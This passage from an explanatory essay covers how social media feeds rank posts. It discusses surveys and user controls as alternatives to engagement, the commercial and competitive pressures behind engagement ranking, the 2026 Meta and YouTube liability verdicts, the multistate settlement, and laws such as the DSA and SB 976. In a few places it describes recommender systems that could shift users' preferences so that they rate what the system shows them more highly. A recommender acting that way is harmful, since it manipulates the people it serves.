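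Other designs let people describe a feed in words or rules. *Bonsai* (2025) sorts a user's stated wishes into levels from "never show" to "always show", then ranks posts by their relevance to those wishes, combined with engagement and recency. *PILOT* (2025) has users write rules that include or exclude posts. It shows which rules applied to each post, so mistakes are easier to find than with 19 interacting sliders.

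Letting users choose their own feeds doesn't remove every feedback loop. Bluesky, a social network, lets users subscribe to thousands of feeds that outsiders run. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text across 250 of these feeds. In a third of 64,853 matched sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whom a feed had never returned before did worse, equivalent to dropping from fifth place to about seventh.

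The main difficulty is that few people use the controls. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes a 2020 workshop at which staff who ran recommenders said that only one or two per cent of users adjusted any controls. Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at a few per cent at most, not counting following accounts as a control. An internal Meta document shows how much the default matters. When users had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35 per cent left them hidden.

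User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether controls work. The 2022 survey by Stray and colleagues cites an experiment in which people were happier with a feed that had controls, even though the controls had random effects. Data from the few people who use real controls can still improve the feed for everyone else. Facebook trained a model on clicks of the small "X" that dismisses a post, to predict which posts each user would dislike. Ratings of posts as worth people's time rose by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

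### Another proxy each time

These signals are also proxies, so it is reasonable to ask what a platform gains by swapping one proxy for another. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, just as exam results mean less when teachers teach to the exam. A feed optimised hard enough for survey answers would show posts that people rate highly for bad reasons.

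But a second proxy helps when its errors differ from those of the first. Annoyed readers reply to the quarrel, which raises its engagement score, but they also say in surveys that they want less of it. A bad item scores well on both measures only when both are wrong about it. This happens with the diet videos, so a check on their accuracy would add more than a third way of asking the man what he likes.

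Survey results are biased because some users are more likely to answer than others. Suppose a tenth of users are miserable on a platform and answer 1 per cent of surveys, while the rest answer 4 per cent. The miserable tenth then supplies under 3 per cent of the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to people who resembled those who hadn't answered, in traits such as age, region and activity. This method can correct for traits the company records, but not for loneliness if nobody has measured it. Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to answer regularly, which would also reduce the fatigue caused by repeatedly surveying everyone.

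Random surveys are harder to game than clicks or reports, because creators can't choose who is surveyed. Groups of users do coordinate reports to bury posts they dislike, and platforms respond by capping the effect of reports or giving less weight to users who abuse them. Bridging makes coordination harder still, since a campaign has to win over its opponents. Creators can still learn what pleases people, though, and a faked video of a rescued puppy might get clicks, good survey ratings and approval from supporters of both political parties.

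The feed may also change the user's preferences until her answers favour what it shows her. Of these designs, only the penalty on preference shift is aimed at that problem, because it also values each item by what she would have wanted before the change. But it relies on estimates of preferences that nobody can observe, so it needs checking as much as the others do.

Stray and colleagues (2022) recommend that companies keep comparing predicted survey answers with real ones. This comparison would show whether creators had learned to exploit errors in the model, but companies would need a separate measure to detect a widening gap between people's answers and how their lives are going.

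### Who decides what is good for people

A company can be accused of paternalism if it demotes posts that people click on but that it thinks they would be better off without. The strength of the accusation depends on whose judgement goes into the score. Surveys and sliders use the user's own judgement, and bridging uses that of other users. The accusation is strongest against classifiers, which rely on the views of the company and the people it pays to label posts. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues add that designers tend to fix the problems that they and their social circles notice, which gives the designers' moral views an influence that users never agreed to.

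Even a survey can hide the company's judgement. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting posts based on the answers may have been sensible, but if the former employees are right, the answers served partly to justify a decision the company had already made.

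A company that ranks by engagement is also deciding which of its users' choices count. Its ranking follows the choices people make while scrolling and disregards the ones they make when they set a time limit, so it isn't neutral. The objection that companies shouldn't make such decisions for users is still a reason to prefer signals that users supply themselves and defaults that they can change.

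Stray, Vendrov and colleagues propose asking people for a considered judgement. A service could show a user what it recommended over the past month and how she used it, give her time to think, and then ask how happy she is with the result. That would let the reflective self from the earlier model influence recommendations without the company deciding what is good for her.

The hardest case is a user whose illness affects their considered judgement. In their 2022 survey, Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer an eating disorder may, or even must, withhold dieting videos a person has asked for. A girl with anorexia might look back on a month of these videos and say she was very happy with them. A desire theorist could still overrule her because the illness frustrates her deeper wishes, and an objective list theorist could do so because health is good for her whatever she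 wants. Overruling the user seems right for a 14-year-old in danger, but much less so for an adult whom a classifier has misjudged, so the answer depends partly on how often the classifier is wrong.

### Measuring well-being over months

A separate measure of well-being would have to detect small effects. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook moved to ranking by "meaningful social interactions", which Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe as an explicit proxy for well-being. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the change and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months.

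To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a company needs about 6,300 people in each group, and for an effect of 0.02 it needs about 39,000. Surveying the same people before and after cuts these numbers by about half if their first answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones. This is another reason to pay a panel. The panel should also include people who stop using the service, because otherwise the results may miss those it has harmed most.

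Partnership on AI describes the IEEE 7010 standard, which recommends measuring users' well-being before and after a change and comparing the difference with that among non-users. Non-users differ from users in many ways, and a bad month in the news may affect the two groups differently. A large platform can get a better comparison by keeping the old ranking for a random group of users.

Nobody knows how long a comparison of ranking methods should last. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), which describes a research platform that repeatedly surveys its news readers, found little or no published work on how long a change in recommendations takes to have an effect or how long the effect lasts. The platform keeps its rotating surveys short by using one question per topic.

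Narrower questions are easier to answer. One platform told the workshop that it is possible to reduce how often strangers send teenagers unwanted messages, but quite difficult to raise general well-being. Instagram found that hiding likes lowered reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent without affecting overall well-being. A company could track several such experiences and look separately at the users most at risk.

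Even a good measure would be hard to put into a scoring formula. Someone who sees 200 posts a day has seen about 6,000 by the time she answers a monthly survey, and her answer doesn't show which of them mattered. A system trained with reinforcement learning could in principle learn which did, and choose months of recommendations to improve her answers. But it could also improve them by changing what satisfies her, as Russell worries a system optimising for clicks would do. Using the measure only to choose between finished rankings would weaken the incentive to change people, although selection could still favour a ranking that lowered their standards.

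## What keeps the engagement objective in place: revenue, competition and law

Companies that have measured the gap between engagement and what their users want still rank largely by engagement. An executive who prefers a calmer feed would have to explain the lost viewing time to shareholders, and that time may go to a competitor.

### Selling attention

Most large social platforms are free to use and sell advertisers the chance to reach their users. In *Regulating Recommending*, Cobbe (2022) describes engagement as a key metric for these companies because it enlarges the audience for targeted advertising. She argues that they show people what they predict will engage them, which often overlaps with what people want, so she doesn't accuse them of lying when they say they personalise feeds for users.

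Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). If revenue were proportional to viewing, a ranking that cut viewing by 1 per cent would cost the company about $2 billion a year. The loss would probably be smaller, because advertisers would bid more for the remaining space.

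The benefit is much harder to budget for, because effects on well-being are small and take months to measure, whereas a drop in viewing shows up within a fortnight. A manager with quarterly targets therefore faces a definite loss in exchange for a gain she may never be able to demonstrate. Even a real gain in well-being may not increase the company's revenue, since a teenager who sleeps better is worth no more to an advertiser unless she also uses the app more.

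Creators also make the engagement objective harder to change. Platforms pay many of them according to the engagement their posts attract, so they make more of whatever the ranking favours. Cobbe describes this as a second feedback loop, alongside the one between users and the system. A company that changed its objective would cut some creators' income, and they might take their videos elsewhere.

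### What a rival gains

Suppose people spend 60 minutes a day on each of two similar apps, A and B. If either company switches to a calmer feed, its users leave ten minutes earlier. They spend six of those minutes on the other app and four on something else.

| Who switches to a calmer feed | Minutes on A | Minutes on B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Only A | 50 | 66 |
| Only B | 66 | 50 |
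| Both | 56 | 56 |

Whatever B does, A loses ten minutes by switching. If both companies switched, each would lose only four. Neither has a commercial reason to go first, even if both would accept a four-minute loss for the sake of their users. The companies are in a similar position to the students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else did.

The six minutes are my assumption, but people move easily between apps. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other apps, although they divided it among many services. Leaving a platform is also a much bigger change than finding its feed slightly duller.

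Competition could instead favour the calmer app if users noticed that it served them better and switched to it. They would have to notice this before the company gave up on the calmer design, and on a social network they would also have to persuade their friends to switch.

### When companies accepted less engagement

Companies have sometimes accepted lower engagement. In January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its roughly 1.4 billion daily users. He presented the change as good for the business in the long run.

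Notifications provide a better test of that claim. Facebook's data scientists reported in 2022 that the company had sent some users far fewer notifications. Visits fell at first, and an ordinary launch test might have led the company to drop the idea. In the longer run, these users became more satisfied and used the app more.

For example, someone who gets 20 alerts a day, most of them trivial, might open 1 in 20, which makes one visit a day. If the company sends only the best four, she initially opens them at the same rate, and her visits fall to 0.2 a day. The company has to wait until she learns that alerts are worth reading, after which she might open 30 per cent of them and visit 1.2 times a day.

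YouTube's demotion of trashy videos followed the same course. In both cases restraint eventually raised use, so a company interested only in long-run traffic would have made the same choice. Neither case shows what a company does when a change helps users but permanently reduces viewing. Companies also choose which experiments to publish, and they are less likely to publish those in which restraint did not raise use.

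A company can also offer restraints that hardly anyone uses. Only 1.1 per cent of teenage users used Meta's daily time limit, according to an internal company document cited in a Los Angeles court and reported in The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*.

### The verdicts of March 2026

That document came up in the first trial to test whether a social media company is liable for addictive design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that addictive use had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

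On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury also found "malice, oppression or fraud", and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. The jurors assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta, so its share of the total is $4.2 million, equal to eleven minutes of revenue at its 2025 rate.

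Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google said that YouTube, which it owns, is a streaming platform and not a social media site. At trial, the companies blamed Kaley's family history and her difficulties at home and school. They also argued that she had turned to the apps to cope, which is the reverse causation that sceptics suspect in surveys. YouTube's data showed that she had watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling video feed, for an average of one minute a day.

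According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, Kaley's lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. They therefore didn't have to rule out these other causes. They pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, which a platform with a chronological feed could also have, so the verdict doesn't establish that ranking harmed her. It also concerns only one person, and the jurors took more than 40 hours to reach it and were not unanimous.

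In June, the judge refused to overturn the social media addiction verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; NewsRadio 630 WLAP, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had broken the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. Meta said it would appeal. Much of the case concerned child sexual exploitation and what the company had concealed about it, so it is less relevant than the Los Angeles case to what the ranking maximises.

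Larger sums may follow. By late May, more than 3,300 addiction cases were pending in California's state courts, according to CNA's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district’s lawsuit*. If each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be about $20 billion, though one award is a poor guide to the rest. The Kentucky district in that report has about 1,600 students, so its $27 million settlement with four companies came to roughly $17,000 per student. A far larger district in Tucson is seeking more than $1.1 billion for a mental health programme, and its case is due to go to trial in February 2027.

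### The New Mexico order and the national settlement

New Mexico's case had a second phase, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. States have traditionally brought such claims against people who block roads or pollute rivers. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled against Meta and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He compared the platforms' harm to children to a factory's smoke, which spreads to families, schools and hospitals (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

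Economists call such a cost an externality, because the person who causes it doesn't bear it. A tax on each tonne of smoke gives a factory a reason to produce less, but a fixed payment for past damage does so only if the owner expects to pay again for future smoke. The $567 million is a fixed payment, so its effect on the ranking depends on how many more judgments Meta expects.

Three weeks later, on 26 August, Meta settled a federal trial with four states and claims by most of the others. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 51 attorneys general. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, and the $18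 billion figure in some reports apparently includes a separate settlement with Texas, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

The settlement and the New Mexico order impose similar rules on users under 18:

| | New Mexico order | National settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, unless a parent allows more |
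| Notifications | Off overnight and during school days | Mostly off from 10 pm to 7 am and in school hours |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Recommendations | No change | Optional feed without personalisation |
| Infinite scroll | No change | No change |
| Duration | 5 years | 10 years for most terms, 5 for the time limits |

KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Biedscheid said he couldn't order changes to the algorithm because of the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) adds that he thought it would harm Meta to restrict its recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll but not its competitors'. The same problem arises in the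 two-app example, where a company that acts alone loses ten minutes instead of four. Meta has said it will appeal, and it has no deadline for making the changes he did order.

A conditional payment in the national settlement is meant to solve that problem. Meta owes about $5 billion of the total only if rivals, including YouTube and TikTok, accept similar rules and payments, in which case it must also tighten its own limits. Meta may still gain if they do, because a company that has already accepted limits does better when its rivals accept them too. In the example, A's viewing would rise from 50 minutes to 56. Meta has published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar restrictions, according to IAPP's *Meta US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*.

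The payments average at most $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.85 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. They don't depend on how long teenagers spend in the apps, so they don't change the value of an extra minute. The time limit does, because Meta gains nothing from holding a girl's interest beyond two hours if she would otherwise scroll for three. But the system still ranks what she sees in those two hours by the responses it predicts, and Meta has as much reason as before to increase another girl's use from 60 minutes to 90.

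The settlement lets Meta keep personalised recommendations, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* A teenager can choose a chronological feed of the accounts she follows, and a parent who uses Meta's supervision tools can make it her default. Since so few teenagers used the time limit, most will probably keep the ranked feed unless a parent changes the default. The time limits and hidden like counts should affect far more people, because Meta has to switch them on for everyone under 18.

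An independent auditor with access to Meta's internal data will assess whether the measures work. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute warns that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If so, outside researchers might learn little from what is in effect a very large test of time limits on teenagers.

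The lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* reports that New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement, which Florida said wasn't tough enough. The September verdict in that report concerns users' privacy, not the ranking of their feeds.

### Is liability for design liability for speech?

The Los Angeles judge let Kaley's case go ahead because her claims concerned product design and not what other people had posted. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that the two can't be separated. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every post is a video of paint drying, and says nobody would be addicted to it. He concludes that the features do harm only through the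 posts they deliver, so holding a company liable for the features means holding it liable for its users' speech.

Masnick also quotes Eric Goldman, who regards the arrangement of posts as a publisher's editorial decision. Every website arranges its content, even if only by putting the newest first. If courts treat these arrangements as product design, Masnick expects Section 230 to protect almost nobody, not even small forums.

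The paint-drying example shows that the harm requires content, but design may still add to it. One can keep the posts the same and change only the design, for instance by sending a girl alerts at two in the morning or delaying them until breakfast. If she sleeps worse with the night-time alerts, the posts can't explain the difference. The judge in Los Angeles asked the jurors to reason this way when she told them to disregard the content Kaley saw.

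This separation is harder to defend for ranking, which works by changing which posts people see. Cobbe instead argues that a video promoting an extremist conspiracy theory matters little if ten people see it, but much more if a recommender shows it to ten million. She would leave users free to post such material and regulate how platforms choose what to show. She accepts that this still raises concerns about free expression, but considers them less serious than those raised by restricting what users say.

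American companies reply that choosing what to show is speech. The Supreme Court gave them some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it treated a platform's selection of other people's posts under its own standards as protected expression. It left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A pure engagement ranking looks very much like such a feed, since its formula includes no judgement of what is worth reading. The Constitution may therefore protect it less than a ranking that includes the company's own judgements of quality.

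Masnick's concern about small forums remains even if this answer is right, because a forum that would win its case may not be able to afford to go to trial.

### Laws aimed at the feed

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, since August 2023. Each year they must assess the risks they pose to minors and to mental well-being, among other things, and how their recommender systems contribute. They must then reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the ranking. This duty can extend to the objective, because a regulator could conclude that optimising for viewing time creates the risk. But the Act doesn't prescribe another objective. Cobbe, writing while the Act was still a proposal, called its risk assessments "lukewarm".

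In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. The Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok would have to change the recommender and add effective breaks. TikTok rejected the finding. Companies can respond to preliminary findings or offer commitments before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. For a company with Meta's 2025 revenue, that would be about $12 billion, or seven times Meta's average yearly payment under the American settlement.

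The Act also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. This version doesn't have to be chronological. A platform could show everyone the posts with the most replies, which might still put a quarrel between strangers first. The rule therefore gives users a choice about their data without changing what the platform maximises. But choosing this version would interrupt the distress loop, because the system could no longer respond to how long a user lingered on a post.

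California's law on addictive feeds, SB 976, works in a similar way for minors. A company needs a parent's consent to show a minor a feed that selects posts using information about the minor or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the minor follows. A federal appeals court let most of the law stand in September 2025. In November Meta (2025) brought its own challenge, arguing that the limits on personalised feeds unconstitutionally restrict what it can show to users aged 13 to 17. Until January 2027 the law covers only users whom a company knows to be minors, but from then on companies must take steps to find out which users are minors.

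New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, has the same basic rule. It takes effect 180 days after the Attorney General issues final regulations, and she published a draft in September 2025. Both states' laws change who may be shown a personalised feed, but the ranking stays the same for adults and for minors whose parents consent.

Cobbe's own proposal would go further. It would make chronological feeds the default for everyone and require companies to put other priorities ahead of engagement. Companies would also have to keep material that promotes self-harm or eating disorders out of their recommendations. A platform that repeatedly failed could lose the right to recommend users' posts. She accepts that some leading platforms might never meet this standard.

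A regulator enforcing such a rule would have to inspect both a company's ranking formula and how the company judges its A/B tests, because the tests can favour viewing time even when the formula leaves it out.
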